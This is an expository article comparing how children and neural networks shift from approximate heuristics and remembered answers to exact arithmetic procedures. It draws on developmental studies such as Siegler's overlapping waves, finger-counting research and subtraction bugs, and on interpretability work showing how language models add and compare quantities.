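# How learning systems shift from approximate heuristics to exact procedures

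## What separates a heuristic from an exact procedure

Children and artificial neural networks both learn to add, and neither starts with a method that works for every pair of numbers. Children count on their fingers, guess, remember a few sums and later learn to work in columns. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many internal numbers set by training, rather than on instructions written by a programmer. Networks can also begin with partial rules and remembered answers, and some small ones end up solving problems that were not in their training data. Developmental psychologists have studied the change in children for decades, and researchers who examine the internal workings of trained networks now study how networks change. The hypothesis that the two changes resemble each other can only be tested by being clear about which kind of method replaces which.

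A strategy is any way of solving a problem. Retrieval means recalling the answer from memory without calculating it. A heuristic is a rule that uses part of the information in a problem to narrow down or guess the answer. An exact procedure, or algorithm, is an ordered set of steps that, carried out correctly, gives the right answer for every input of its kind. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) classify a cue as a heuristic if a rule based on it alone disagrees with the correct rule on any problem in the full range. By this definition, "the bigger numeral is the bigger length" is a heuristic, however often it succeeds, because it wrongly ranks 110 cm as longer than 1.2 m.

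Learning can begin with an exact procedure, as when children first add by counting out two piles of blocks, which is slow but exact. Vogel and De Smedt (2021), in *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities*, describe how practice then strengthens the link between a problem and its answer until the child can retrieve the answer from memory. Children can use these remembered facts to break a problem into steps, solving 8 + 6 as 8 + 2 = 10 and then 10 + 4 = 14. They keep all these strategies but change how often they use each one, a pattern the psychologist Robert Siegler called overlapping waves. For larger numbers, the column method taught in school is only one of the exact methods. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found nine strategies among third and fifth graders.

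### Three ways to add 47 and 38

Someone who has seen 47 + 38 often enough can recall that the answer is 85. Recall is fast, but it doesn't help with 47 + 39.

A person could also combine two partial rules. The number 47 lies between 45 and 49, and 38 lies between 35 and 39, so the sum falls between 80 and 90. A 7 and an 8 in the ones place give a sum that ends in 5. Each rule leaves many answers open, but only 85 satisfies both. The rules can be applied in either order because neither depends on the other's result. Together they form a very small bag of heuristics, which is a set of separate heuristics whose combined outputs produce an answer without an ordered sequence of steps. Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, may add in a similar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) traces how Claude adds 36 and 59, and describes one path for the rough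 size of the answer and another for its last digit.

Such a bundle can be perfectly reliable for small numbers, even though each rule is inexact by itself. Suppose a person can place any number from 0 to 99 in the right block of five. Knowing the blocks of two numbers narrows their sum to nine consecutive candidates (80 to 88 in the example). The last digit of the sum then identifies the right one, because no two of nine consecutive numbers share a last digit. So 400 facts about pairs of blocks and 100 facts about pairs of last digits are enough to get all 10,000 sums in that range right.

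Column addition is an exact procedure. To add 47 and 38, we first add the ones, 7 + 8 = 15, then write the 5 and carry the 1 to the tens column. Adding the tens and the carry gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85.

The sum 4,747 + 3,838 also ends in 5, but an estimate with the same proportional accuracy as before places it only between 8,000 and 9,000, where a hundred numbers end in 5. To settle the answer, the estimate would have to narrow to 8,580–8,590. A window of ten is about 12 percent of 85 but only about 0.12 percent of 8,585, so the estimate has to be a hundred times more precise. The number of stored facts also grows sharply. Numbers up to 9,999 fill 2,000 blocks of five, which make four million pairs, compared with 400 for numbers up to 99.

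Column addition solves 4,747 + 3,838 with the same steps it uses for 47 + 38. It adds 7 + 8, carries the 1, and adds 4 + 3 + 1, then repeats these steps for the remaining two columns to get 8,585.

Adding more rules could repair the bundle for a while. A rule for the last two digits ("47 and 38 end in 85") would let the estimate be less precise, but it would need a table with 10,000 entries. Adding the ones first and carrying into the tens gives the same two digits with much less to store. One rule then depends on another rule's result, and the bundle has started to become column addition. The two kinds of strategy are distinct, but a learner could move from one to the other gradually.

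### Three marks of an exact procedure

An exact procedure works on inputs of any length, passes intermediate results from step to step, and errs only through mistakes in carrying out its steps. An observer can check for each of these properties, but each check has a limitation.

Length is the easiest to test, by giving the learner longer numbers than any it has practised on. Accuracy can decline gently with length even when the procedure is exact, because slips add up. A learner who gets each column right 99 times in 100 will get only about 82 in 100 twenty-column sums right. The two-rule bundle's accuracy falls much faster, since a single extra digit leaves about ten possible answers to guess among.

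Intermediate results matter because they imply a causal prediction. If the tens column uses the carry, changing the carry from 1 to 0 should change the tens digit of the answer but not the ones digit. This test can't be applied to the bundle of heuristics because it has no carry.

A child who answers 75 to 47 + 38 may have forgotten the carry, or may have misjudged the size of the sum and put it in the seventies. One wrong answer doesn't show which happened, but a pattern of errors over many problems can. Forgetting the carry makes the answer too small, and it can happen only in problems that require a carry. Misjudging the size can make the answer too large or too small, and can happen just as easily in a problem without a carry, such as 41 + 38.

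None of the marks requires every step of the procedure to be of the same kind. A child who recalls that 7 + 8 is 15 and a child who counts it out on fingers both carry out the column procedure. The computer scientist Thomas Seiller (2026) makes this point formally in *Mathematical Informatics*, where he defines an algorithm as a finite graph of operations, separate from the programs that implement it. His example is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which textbooks write either with repeated subtraction or with a single "take the remainder" operation. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but a program that finds the remainder another way implements only the remainder version. One program therefore implements many algorithms at different levels of detail, and we can identify a single algorithm only after choosing a level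 of detail.

### How a transformer learns to add

The transformer is the type of neural network used in current language models. It takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the row, and blocks of simple units called neurons transform the information at each position. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token.

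Training starts from random settings. A program shows the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over a very large amount of text. In the smaller experiments on arithmetic, researchers use sums instead of text. The score depends only on the predicted answer, so a network that memorized 85 and a network that calculated it by carrying a 1 would score the same on 47 + 38. Anthropic writes that models "learn their own strategies to solve problems", and the developers do not know in advance what those strategies are.

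The form of the input can make one strategy more natural than another. Meta's language model Llama3-8B processes every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it receives "47 + 38 =" as four tokens, without the tens and ones digits separated. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the procedures people use depend on splitting numbers into digits, and that a model that processes each digit separately might work differently.

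During training, engineers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints. Researchers can later go back to any checkpoint, test it on any problem and examine its internal workings, which nobody can do with an earlier state of a child. Nikankin and colleagues studied public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000.

### Why right answers do not identify a strategy

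Retrieval, the two rules and the columns all give 85. Any of these strategies would produce a perfect score on problems like those the learner has practised, so such a score is not evidence for one over the others. It is also hard to rule out that a language model is already familiar with a problem, because its training text contains a vast number of sums. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance on arithmetic correlated with how often the numbers occurred in the training text. A model using a column procedure would not be expected to do better on common numbers.

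This problem also occurs outside arithmetic. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers trained to give directions between points in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but it had no coherent map of the street network.

Finer measurements of performance can also mislead. For years the leading account of young children's addition was the min model, in which a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller. It predicts that solution times rise linearly with the smaller number, and average times did. In a 1987 study, Siegler collected solution times and children's reports of how they solved the problems. The average times again rose linearly, but he concluded that the model was wrong and that the pattern came from pooling trials on which children had used different strategies.

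With a network, researchers can look inside. They often begin by looking for a circuit, the subset of the network's parts that does most of the work on a task. Three tools recur:

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the answer or a carry, out of the network's internal activity. A successful probe establishes that the information is present, though the network may make no use of it.
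- Ablation switches off part of the network, for instance by setting some neurons to zero, to see what that part contributes.
- Activation patching replaces internal activity with activity recorded on another problem. If activity from "21 + 17 =", put into one component during "226 − 68 =", pulls the answer towards 38, that component helps to determine the answer.

### Is "bag of heuristics" a testable claim?

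People who study neural networks disagree about whether the phrase "bag of heuristics" explains anything. Critics object that a large enough bag could describe any mechanism. An electronic calculator adds by an exact procedure, yet each of its logic gates applies a trivial local rule. If "heuristic" means any simple local function, and heuristics in one layer may feed heuristics in the next, then the calculator is a bag of heuristics too. Defenders reply that the phrase still guides research by directing attention to small rules that a person could understand, but this largely concedes that it doesn't explain how a network works. To become a hypothesis, the phrase needs limits on how simple the rules are, how many there are and how they combine.

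Saying that a neural network runs an algorithm can also be trivially true, because, as Seiller notes, the complete list of the network's operations would itself qualify as an algorithm under his definition. He therefore asks for a succinct algorithm, whose description grows more slowly than the program it describes. By a counting argument, the share of programs that have a succinct algorithm shrinks towards zero as programs get larger. This result covers programs in general, and training does not pick networks at random, so it doesn't establish what any particular trained network contains. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a large network has learned a compact procedure.

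Calling a network a "bag of heuristics" can be a testable claim when a study specifies the heuristics and how they combine. Nikankin and colleagues say that the rules combine without order, and they name types of rule, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180". If they are right, ablating the neurons for one type should reduce accuracy more on the sums it applies to than on other sums, a prediction that could have turned out false. They also acknowledge that people devised these types and that the network may divide the work differently.

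Sasaki and colleagues also tested the heuristic account against alternatives. They asked language models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact procedure would convert both to one unit and compare them. A bag of heuristics might weigh two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, and should fail when the cues conflict and the true difference is small. The models did lose accuracy when the quantities were close. The researchers then examined how one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, compared metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. The two cues accounted for about 76 percent of the variation in its preferences, while the true difference in size accounted for about 2 percent.

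That is good evidence against plain conversion followed by comparison, at least for answers given without written reasoning. It is weaker evidence for a bag of heuristics, because the cues only had to outperform the listed alternatives, and Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not rule out other mechanisms. For addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* offers a serious alternative. They studied three mid-sized language models and described a single "Clock" algorithm, which represents numbers on a spiral and adds them by manipulating the spirals. Part of the disagreement with the bag-of-heuristics account may be about level of detail, since many small rules could together carry out one rotation. The rest is a factual disagreement about whether the parts contribute independently or some of them need a result that others have already computed.

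## Observing how children's arithmetic strategies change

Researchers have to infer a child's strategies by timing the answer, watching the child's hands, asking how the child got the answer, or studying what the child wrote down. Much of the early work relied on timing. In *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts*, for example, researchers gave first graders simple additions on three days and analysed the times from the third day, when the children knew the routine.

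Children's solution times seemed to confirm the min model, in which children always count on from the larger number. The model predicts that solution times rise in a straight line with the smaller number. According to Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, this prediction had held for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education.

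The children in his 1987 study, however, described five strategies, and most children described at least three. They reported counting on from the larger number on only 36% of trials (a trial is one child's attempt at one problem). On those trials, the min model accounted for 86% of the variation in solution times, a better fit than in earlier studies. On trials where children reported some other strategy, it always accounted for less than 40%. This is also good evidence that the children's reports were informative, because sorting the trials by made-up reports would not have improved the fit.

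Average times can fit a model that describes only a third of the trials. Suppose that children either recall an answer in 2 seconds or count from one in 8 seconds, and never count on. If they recall 90% of the answers when the smaller number is 1, 80% when it is 2 and 70% when it is 3, the average times are 2.6, 3.2 and 3.8 seconds. These averages rise in a straight line only because the mix of strategies changes. The real mix changed in a similar way, with children recalling answers mostly when both numbers were small and counting from one mostly when both were large.

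### Catching a discovery as it happens

Comparing six-year-olds with eight-year-olds can mislead in the same way as averaging over trials. If each age group has a most common strategy, children appear to switch abruptly from one strategy to the next. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports Siegler's view that closer inspection doesn't support this pattern. In his overlapping waves account, a new strategy gradually becomes more common and may later decline, while older ones persist long after better ones have appeared.

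To tell whether a child's strategies overlap like waves or replace one another in steps, researchers need many observations of the same child. *The microgenetic method* (1991) describes an approach in which researchers observe individual children throughout the period of change, observe them often relative to the speed of the change, and analyse every trial to infer how the child solved it. This takes a lot of time and effort, but it can pick up short-lived strategies that a yearly test would miss.

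*Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) used the method to test the wave account statistically. The study assessed 98 children once a week for eight weeks as they learned single-digit multiplication. It fitted a latent growth model, which estimates a starting point and a rate of change for each child instead of a single curve for the group. The results confirmed gradual, overlapping shifts. Starting points and rates of change in strategy were strongly related to those in accuracy, and children's working memory predicted both.

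Siegler and Jenkins (1989) wanted to identify the exact trial on which a child first counts on from the larger number. Over 11 weeks, they filmed eight four- and five-year-olds, who had shown no sign of knowing the strategy, solving addition problems. After each problem, the experimenter asked how the child had found the answer, said whether it was right and gave a gold star if it was. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) reports that seven of the eight children began counting on, although as far as the researchers could tell, nobody had taught them to.

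At school these children were learning the sum strategy. To add 2 and 3, a child counts out two fingers on one hand, counts out three on the other, and then counts all five from one. All eight children invented a shortcut that needs only one count. They counted "1, 2" on the first hand and continued with "3, 4, 5" on the second. Some then began with the larger number but still counted it out from one. A child who counts on from the larger number doesn't need to count it out, and just says "3" and continues with "4, 5".

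Siegler and Jenkins found no sign that children invented a new method because the old one had gotten them stuck, as many theories of learning would predict. The children made most of their discoveries on ordinary problems such as 2 + 5, 4 + 1 and 3 + 1, and some had already solved the same problem by an older method. The children took longer than usual on the trial where they discovered the new method and just before it, but their error rates did not suggest that the problems were especially hard.

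From the eighth week, the researchers added problems such as 2 + 23, which are tedious to solve by counting from one but easy by counting on. In his 1988 paper, written while the study was running, Siegler reported that counting on had risen from 15% to 65% of counting trials within two sessions, and that the new problems seemed to promote its discovery. The final analysis showed that the problems led children who had already discovered the strategy to use it far more, but did not prompt the others to discover it.

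Jones and VanLehn go further and write that no child first used counting-on with one of these problems, but the list of first uses they quote includes 1 + 24. Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, report that 71% of the same discoveries occurred on small problems and 14.5% on each of two harder kinds. Those figures fit five, one and one of the seven children, so one child probably did make the discovery on a very hard problem.

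Grupe and Bray also ran their own study, in which 27 kindergartners had two sessions a week for 12 weeks. Here too, children found new strategies on problems they could already solve, and at least 78% of their answers on discovery trials were right. But they discovered counting on from the larger number equally often on small, large and very large problems, although small problems made up half of each session. They were therefore twice as likely to discover it on any given harder problem as on any given small one. Children didn't need to fail before finding a new strategy, but a good reason to save effort seems to have helped.

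The sum strategy, the shortcut and counting on all give the right answer when a child carries them out correctly. The seven children had therefore moved from one exact procedure to another that took less effort, with no wrong answers to alert them. Siegler and Jenkins suggested that being stuck may matter mainly for changes that affect the answers, and less for changes that only make a method quicker or more elegant. A shift from a heuristic to an exact procedure does affect the answers, and their study does not show whether failure prompts it.

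Some of the children knew at once that they had done something new, and one called it a "smart answer". Others denied counting on even when the video showed them doing it. The more aware children went on to use the strategy on about 60% of the trials on which they counted, compared with less than 10% for the others. Being able to describe a strategy might help a child use it again. More able children may also have been better at both, and seven children are too few to tell.

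### Shortcuts that children use before they can report them

Siegler and Elsbeth Stern studied this gap between doing and reporting with a task in which timing could reveal it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes their 1998 experiment, in which 31 German second graders solved problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 5 − 5, in weekly sessions over eight weeks. A child can add and then subtract, or can notice that the last two numbers cancel and answer 18 right away.

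The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if the child gave it within four seconds, showed no visible calculation, and reported not adding or subtracting. If the child answered just as quickly but claimed to have calculated, they counted it as an unconscious shortcut. Almost 90% of the children used the unconscious shortcut first. Their solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three trials before the first unconscious shortcut to less than 3 seconds on the trial when they first used it.

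In four of the sessions, some children received only problems that cancel, while others received an equal mix of cancelling problems and problems such as 18 + 5 − 7. Children who had practised only the cancelling problems used the unconscious shortcut on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported the shortcut, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment. They then kept using the shortcut for the rest of the session. When the next session began a week later, most of them had gone back to calculating. On each of the first four trials, fewer than 35% used the shortcut, though more than 90% were using it again by the end of the session.

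The word "unconscious" is an interpretation, because a child who thinks that adults want to see calculation might notice the cancellation, answer in three seconds and still claim to have added. But a child who usually needs 12 seconds to calculate probably could not have done so in under three. At the least, then, children can use a strategy before they report using it.

Children who practised only the cancelling problems also carried the shortcut over to new kinds of problem more often, including kinds on which it fails, such as 18 + 5 + 5. Saying the first number always gives the right answer to A + B − B. A child who does this after checking that the last two numbers cancel has an exact procedure for such problems, while a child who does it whenever the last two numbers are the same has a heuristic that happened to be right on every practice problem. The two children would get identical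 scores until they were given problems like A + B + B.

### Three years of finger counting

The microgenetic studies of addition followed a few dozen children at most, for a few months. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 children in the Swiss canton of Vaud for three years, testing them every six months from age 4½ to 7½. Each child received ten additions with numbers up to 5. Children who got at least eight right received eight more, in which the second number was between 6 and 9. The children could use their fingers, and the researchers identified their strategies from video.

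They distinguished three finger strategies. In modelling, a child adds 4 + 3 by raising four fingers on one hand and three on the other, then counting all seven. In concrete counting-on, the child counts out both numbers in a single run from "one" to "seven", much like the shortcut that Siegler and Jenkins saw. In counting-on, the child starts from "four" and uses fingers only for "five, six, seven". Arthur Baroody had proposed in 1987 that concrete counting-on is a step between modelling and counting-on, but nobody had followed a large group of children to check.

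The table gives the share of problems on which finger users employed each strategy, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

| Age | Modelling | Concrete counting-on | Counting-on | Other finger use | Mental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4½ | 21 (64) | 12 (42) | 1 (100) | 15 (15) | 51 (38) |
| 5 | 28 (57) | 17 (45) | 2 (100) | 8 (33) | 46 (59) |
| 5½ | 29 (58) | 13 (50) | 2 (79) | 8 (45) | 49 (72) |
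| 6 | 25 (67) | 10 (55) | 4 (89) | 6 (62) | 54 (80) |
| 6½ | 20 (73) | 7 (47) | 5 (88) | 6 (75) | 62 (85) |
| 7 | 10 (79) | 4 (70) | 8 (85) | 6 (82) | 72 (94) |
| 7½ | 4 (82) | 1 (79) | 12 (92) | 3 (89) | 80 (96) |

The group of children described changes from row to row. Only 33 children used their fingers at the first session, compared with 112 at the fourth and 81 at the last. The mix of problems also became harder as more children qualified for the second set, so the figures probably understate how much the children improved.

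Even so, the waves are easy to see. Children used every strategy at every age, but modelling was most common at 5½ and had almost disappeared two years later. Counting-on slowly became more common and overtook the other finger strategies only at the last session.

Up to age 6½, concrete counting-on gave the right answer only 42% to 55% of the time, well below modelling, although it is supposed to be the more advanced strategy. Krenger and colleagues suggest that it reflects a better understanding of addition but puts more load on working memory. A child who models 4 + 3 has both numbers laid out before the final count begins. A child who counts on has to say "five, six, seven" while remembering that these words stand for the first, second and third of the added fingers.

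Weaker children used the strategy more, which may partly explain its poor accuracy. On the easier problems, children who had not qualified for the second set used it 12% of the time, compared with 3% for those who had. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the strategy went with poor accuracy at both skill levels. Children who relied on it alone at 5½ had the highest average score at 7½, 41.9 points out of 46, compared with 36.1 for those who had only modelled. The first group had at most eight children, so this is only a hint that the strategy helps children do better later. If it does, a learner's accuracy can fall because the learner has moved on to a better idea.

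#### Children who skipped or reversed steps

The study had complete records that included some finger use for 142 children. Of these, 57 showed all three finger strategies, 40 of them in an order that fits Baroody's proposal. However, 27 of the 40 first showed two or three of the strategies in the same session, which weakens the support for the proposal. Only 13 children were seen to adopt the strategies one at a time.

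Another 17 children showed all three strategies in a different order, and 11 of them started with the supposed middle step. Among the 54 children who showed two strategies, nine showed them in reverse order, while 20 used modelling and counting-on without showing the strategy in between. The remaining 31 children showed only one of the three strategies, or finger movements that the researchers couldn't classify. Krenger and colleagues found no evidence that children who departed from the usual order were weaker at arithmetic.

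Some of these departures may be gaps in the record, since a child could pick up a strategy and drop it again between sessions. The usual order also doesn't establish that one strategy grows out of another, because parents or teachers may have taught some children the counting-on strategy. The best test would be to teach children one strategy and see whether they pick up the next one sooner. Baroody tried this by training 17 children to model sums, but the results were inconclusive.

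The children also differed in which strategy they used just before moving to mental arithmetic. Of the 70 who stopped using their fingers before the study ended, 31 used counting-on in their last session with fingers, but 28 still used modelling. One reason may be that, according to an earlier study by the same group, children tend to go straight from modelling to a mental strategy with doubles such as 3 + 3.

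Like the strategies in Siegler and Jenkins's study, all three finger strategies are exact procedures if a child carries them out correctly. Any move from guessing to exact answers therefore happened mainly on the problems in the mental column, where accuracy rose from 38% to 96%. That column covers every problem that a finger user solved without visibly using fingers. A child might guess at 4½ and recall the answer or count silently at 7½, but these would look much the same on video.

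### What happens after children learn the column methods

Schools teach column addition and subtraction as explicit sequences of steps, so we know when an exact procedure became available to pupils. *Children's Arithmetic Strategy Use and Strategy Change* (Sievert, Hickendorff and colleagues, 2025) analysed written work by 1,947 pupils in northern Germany at the end of grade 3 and again at the end of grade 4. The curriculum introduces the column algorithms in the second half of grade 3. Before that, pupils learn methods that treat numbers as wholes. With the jump method, for example, a pupil solves 701 − 698 by subtracting 600, then 90, then 8. With the split method, a pupil works on the hundreds, tens and ones separately and combines the results. A pupil can also count up from 698 to 701.

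In both years, the pupils solved the same five problems, including 702 − 698 and 7,156 − 2,478, using whatever method they found fastest and most accurate. The researchers recorded "mental computation" whenever a pupil wrote only the answer. The table again gives each strategy's share, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

| Strategy | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Written algorithm | 55.7 (71) | 55.0 (74) |
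| Mental computation | 33.0 (48) | 39.8 (61) |
| Split | 5.1 (50) | 2.7 (37) |
| Jump | 2.3 (53) | 0.5 (65) |
| Other methods with whole numbers | 3.9 (21) | 2.0 (28) |

In these totals, use of the written algorithm changed little during grade 4. To see what individual pupils did, Sievert and colleagues used latent transition analysis. This method groups pupils by their pattern of strategies across all five problems and estimates how likely the members of each group are to move to another group by the next test.

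In this analysis, slightly more than half of all pupils changed strategy group within the year. The share who used the written algorithm on almost every problem fell from 47.6% to 38.7%, while the share who combined it with mental computation rose from 17.1% to 29.3%. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall figure of 55%. Of the pupils who used the algorithm consistently in grade 3, an estimated 57% continued to do so, 25% began to combine methods and 14% moved to mostly mental computation.

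Pupils with more arithmetical knowledge were more likely to begin combining methods. That looks like good judgement, since the written algorithm is useful for 7,156 − 2,478 but a waste of effort for 702 − 698. Combining methods doesn't seem to have made them much less accurate. In grade 4, pupils who combined methods got 71% of the problems right, and those who consistently used the written algorithm got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So even after children have a procedure that works for every problem, they keep choosing among several strategies.

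The accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of each strategy, because pupils chose their own methods and those who wrote nothing down may also have differed from the others in confidence or care. Most of the overall improvement, from 60% to 67% correct, came from mental computation, which became more common and more accurate.

### Procedures that are consistent and wrong

Even in grade 4, about a quarter of the answers pupils got with the written algorithm were wrong. Some of these errors were presumably slips by pupils who knew the steps but made a mistake in one. Others may have come from pupils who accurately followed a wrong procedure.

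John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a computer program called BUGGY to find faulty procedures in pupils' subtraction. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) describe what BUGGY and its successor, DEBUGGY, found in the work of thousands of students. They use "bug" to mean a precise error in a procedure that reproduces every digit of a pupil's test answers, both right and wrong. Random mistakes would very rarely meet this standard. They had observed 89 bugs in subtraction.

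One of the bugs affects borrowing from a zero. In 306 − 187, the pupil can't take 7 from 6 and has to borrow from the tens column, where the digit is 0. The pupil changes the 0 to a 9, which is correct, but doesn't go on to take 1 from the 3 in the hundreds column. The rest follows normally:

- Ones: 16 − 7 = 9
- Tens: 9 − 8 = 1
- Hundreds: 3 − 1 = 2

The pupil writes 219, but the correct answer is 119. The same pupil solves 364 − 187 correctly, because that problem has no zero to borrow from. On 103 − 45, the pupil writes 158, which is also 100 too much.

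This procedure has ordered steps, works on numbers of any length and passes results from one column to the next. If a researcher changed what the pupil borrowed, the answer would change too. The procedure would pass two of the tests for an exact procedure, length and the use of intermediate results, as long as no test problem had a zero where the procedure goes wrong. The flaw shows only in the pattern of errors. The steps depend on one another, so the procedure isn't a bag of heuristics either. A learner can therefore acquire a procedure that has the form of an algorithm but gives wrong answers to some problems.

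### Where faulty steps come from

Brown and VanLehn propose that a bug begins when a pupil who has never learned a rule, or has forgotten it, reaches a step that he or she can't carry out. The pupil improvises a repair and continues, where a computer program would halt.

One gap in a pupil's knowledge can lead to several bugs. A pupil who doesn't know how to borrow will get stuck on the ones column of 81 − 38. The pupil might take 1 from 8 instead and arrive at 57 rather than 43. Another might write 0 in the ones column, reasoning that nothing is left when you take eight things from one. A third might abandon the problem.

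Brown and VanLehn's theory generated 33 procedures by removing rules from a correct procedure and applying a short list of repairs. When they first tested it, in September 1979, researchers had already seen 16 of these procedures in pupils' work, and by December they had seen 21. The theory had predicted some bugs before anyone observed them, but it explained fewer than a quarter of the 89 known bugs.

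Repair theory may also explain why some pupils show one bug on a test and a different one a few days later. A pupil with the same gap in the procedure can improvise a different repair the second time. Brown and VanLehn offer this as a hypothesis, supported by pairs of bugs that replace each other in the same pupils and can be derived from the same gap.

VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argues that pupils learn written arithmetic mainly by working out the procedure from examples, rather than by understanding the teacher's explanation. A pupil who has seen few examples with a zero in the top number would then have little basis for working out how to handle the zero.

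Getting stuck plays a clear role here, unlike in the discovery of counting on, but it doesn't reliably lead to a correct method. None of the children in Siegler and Jenkins's study adopted a strategy that suggested a misunderstanding of addition, but one difference is that they were told after every problem whether their answer was right. A pupil working alone through a page of subtractions can repeat an improvised step many times before anyone marks it.

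Bugs don't explain all of children's errors. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, note that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Written answers alone don't show whether those children were careless, switched between repairs, or used procedures missing from the programs' catalogues.

### What each kind of record leaves out

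A pupil who writes only "4" under 702 − 698 may have counted up from 698, subtracted in columns mentally, or guessed. Sievert and colleagues had to classify all three as mental computation. They cite Csaba Csíkos's study of three-digit mental arithmetic, in which children used the written algorithm in their heads on 21% to 28% of problems. So some of the pupils who appeared to use the column method less in grade 4 may only have stopped writing it down.

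Video helps when a child's fingers or lips move. In the Swiss study, two people who watched the same recordings agreed on the finger strategy 95% of the time, but this only means that both saw the same movements. When children hid their fingers or moved them too slightly, the researchers had to record the strategy as "other", a category that covered 15% of the problems at age 4½.

Researchers could also ask pupils how they solved each problem. Siegler writes that reports given immediately after a problem are valid from about the age of five, and that asking for them doesn't change the strategies children use. In his 1987 study, the reports fit the solution times, which supports their validity, at least for counting. If asking did affect strategy use, children might start to choose strategies that are easy to explain. Reports are least reliable when a strategy is new, which is when researchers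 studying change need them most. Siegler and Stern could detect the shortcuts children didn't report only because they had also timed every answer.

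## Experiments on approximate number sense and exact arithmetic

Children can judge quantities roughly long before they can count. Psychologists attribute this to the approximate number system, a sense of how many objects are present that needs no words or symbols. People share it with many animals, from fish to apes. Lautrey (2018), in *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways*, reports that six-month-old infants need a ratio of about 1 to 2 to notice a change in number, such as from 8 dots to 16. By nine months they can tell 8 from 12, and adults can tell quantities apart at a ratio of about 7 to 8.

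One influential idea is that exact arithmetic grows out of the approximate number sense. If so, children reach exact procedures by building on an approximate heuristic, and a neural network might do the same. If exact number comes from number words instead, the approximate sense is a separate ability that children use alongside arithmetic. Researchers have tried to settle this by testing people who have few number words, following children over time, and training one ability to see whether the other improves.

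### A formula for approximate comparison

In the usual test, a person sees two sets of dots, too briefly to count them, and says which has more. Accuracy improves as the difference between the numbers grows (the distance effect). For a given difference, accuracy falls as the numbers get larger (the size effect). *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* explains that both effects follow Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a person or animal can notice is a constant fraction of the quantity.

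The standard model treats each impression of number as a random draw from a bell curve. As *Are there rapid feedback effects on Approximate Number System acuity?* sets out, the curve for n dots has its centre at n and a standard deviation of w × n. The constant w is the Weber fraction, and a smaller w means a sharper sense of number. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve. Its centre is the true difference and, because variances add, its standard deviation is w√(n1² + n2²). The person makes a mistake when the difference comes out with the wrong sign, so the chance of a correct answer is

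P(correct) = Φ(|n1 − n2| / (w√(n1² + n2²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose someone with w = 0.15 compares 16 dots with 20. The difference is 4, and 0.15 × √(16² + 20²) is about 3.84. Dividing 4 by 3.84 gives about 1.04, and Φ(1.04) is about 0.85, so this person should be right about 85% of the time. Doubling the numbers to 32 and 40 doubles both the difference and the divisor, so the expected accuracy is still about 85%.

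Young children are much less precise. In *Symbolic Number Abilities Predict Later Approximate Number System Acuity in Preschool Children*, Mussolin, Nys and colleagues (2014) measured an average w of 0.42 in children aged about four, and 0.26 seven months later. By the formula, their accuracy in comparing 16 with 20 would have risen from about 65% to 73%.

Sharpening this sense can't by itself produce exact arithmetic. With w = 0.15, a person comparing 85 dots with 86 would be right only 52% of the time. To reach 99%, w would have to fall to about 0.0036, roughly forty times sharper, and accuracy would still drop for larger numbers that differ by one. The approximate number system can narrow down an answer, as the size estimate does in the two-rule method for 47 + 38, but another process has to determine the exact number.

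### Two accounts of how exact number begins

On the mapping account, children learn what number words mean by attaching them to the approximate quantities they already perceive. If so, children with a sharper sense of number should learn the words more easily.

The psychologist Susan Carey proposes instead that children learn exact number words without needing the approximate number system. Infants also have a second system, which tracks up to three or four individual objects exactly. Mussolin and colleagues explain that, in Carey's account, children use this system and everyday words for quantity to learn "two" and "three". They then work out from its place in the counting list that "five" means one more than four. They attach number words to rough quantities only later.

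The crucial step in Carey's account is the cardinal principle, which says that the last word in a count gives the number of objects in the set. Experimenters test for it by asking a child to put, for example, four toy fish in a bowl. Many children who can recite the number words up to ten can't do this. *Acquisition of the Cardinal Principle Coincides with Improvement in Approximate Number System* (Shusterman, Slusser and colleagues, 2016) describes how children first learn to give one fish correctly, then many months later two, then three and perhaps four. Shortly afterwards, they learn to give the next several numbers all at once. These children have moved from a few separately learned cases to an exact procedure that works as far as they can count.

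Even then, children may not connect number words well to approximate quantities. Mathieu Le Corre and Carey found that children who can count out ten objects don't necessarily say "ten", or anything close to it, when they see ten objects for only a second. This supports Carey's order of events. But the study compared different children at one point in time, and naming a quantity quickly may be harder than counting it.

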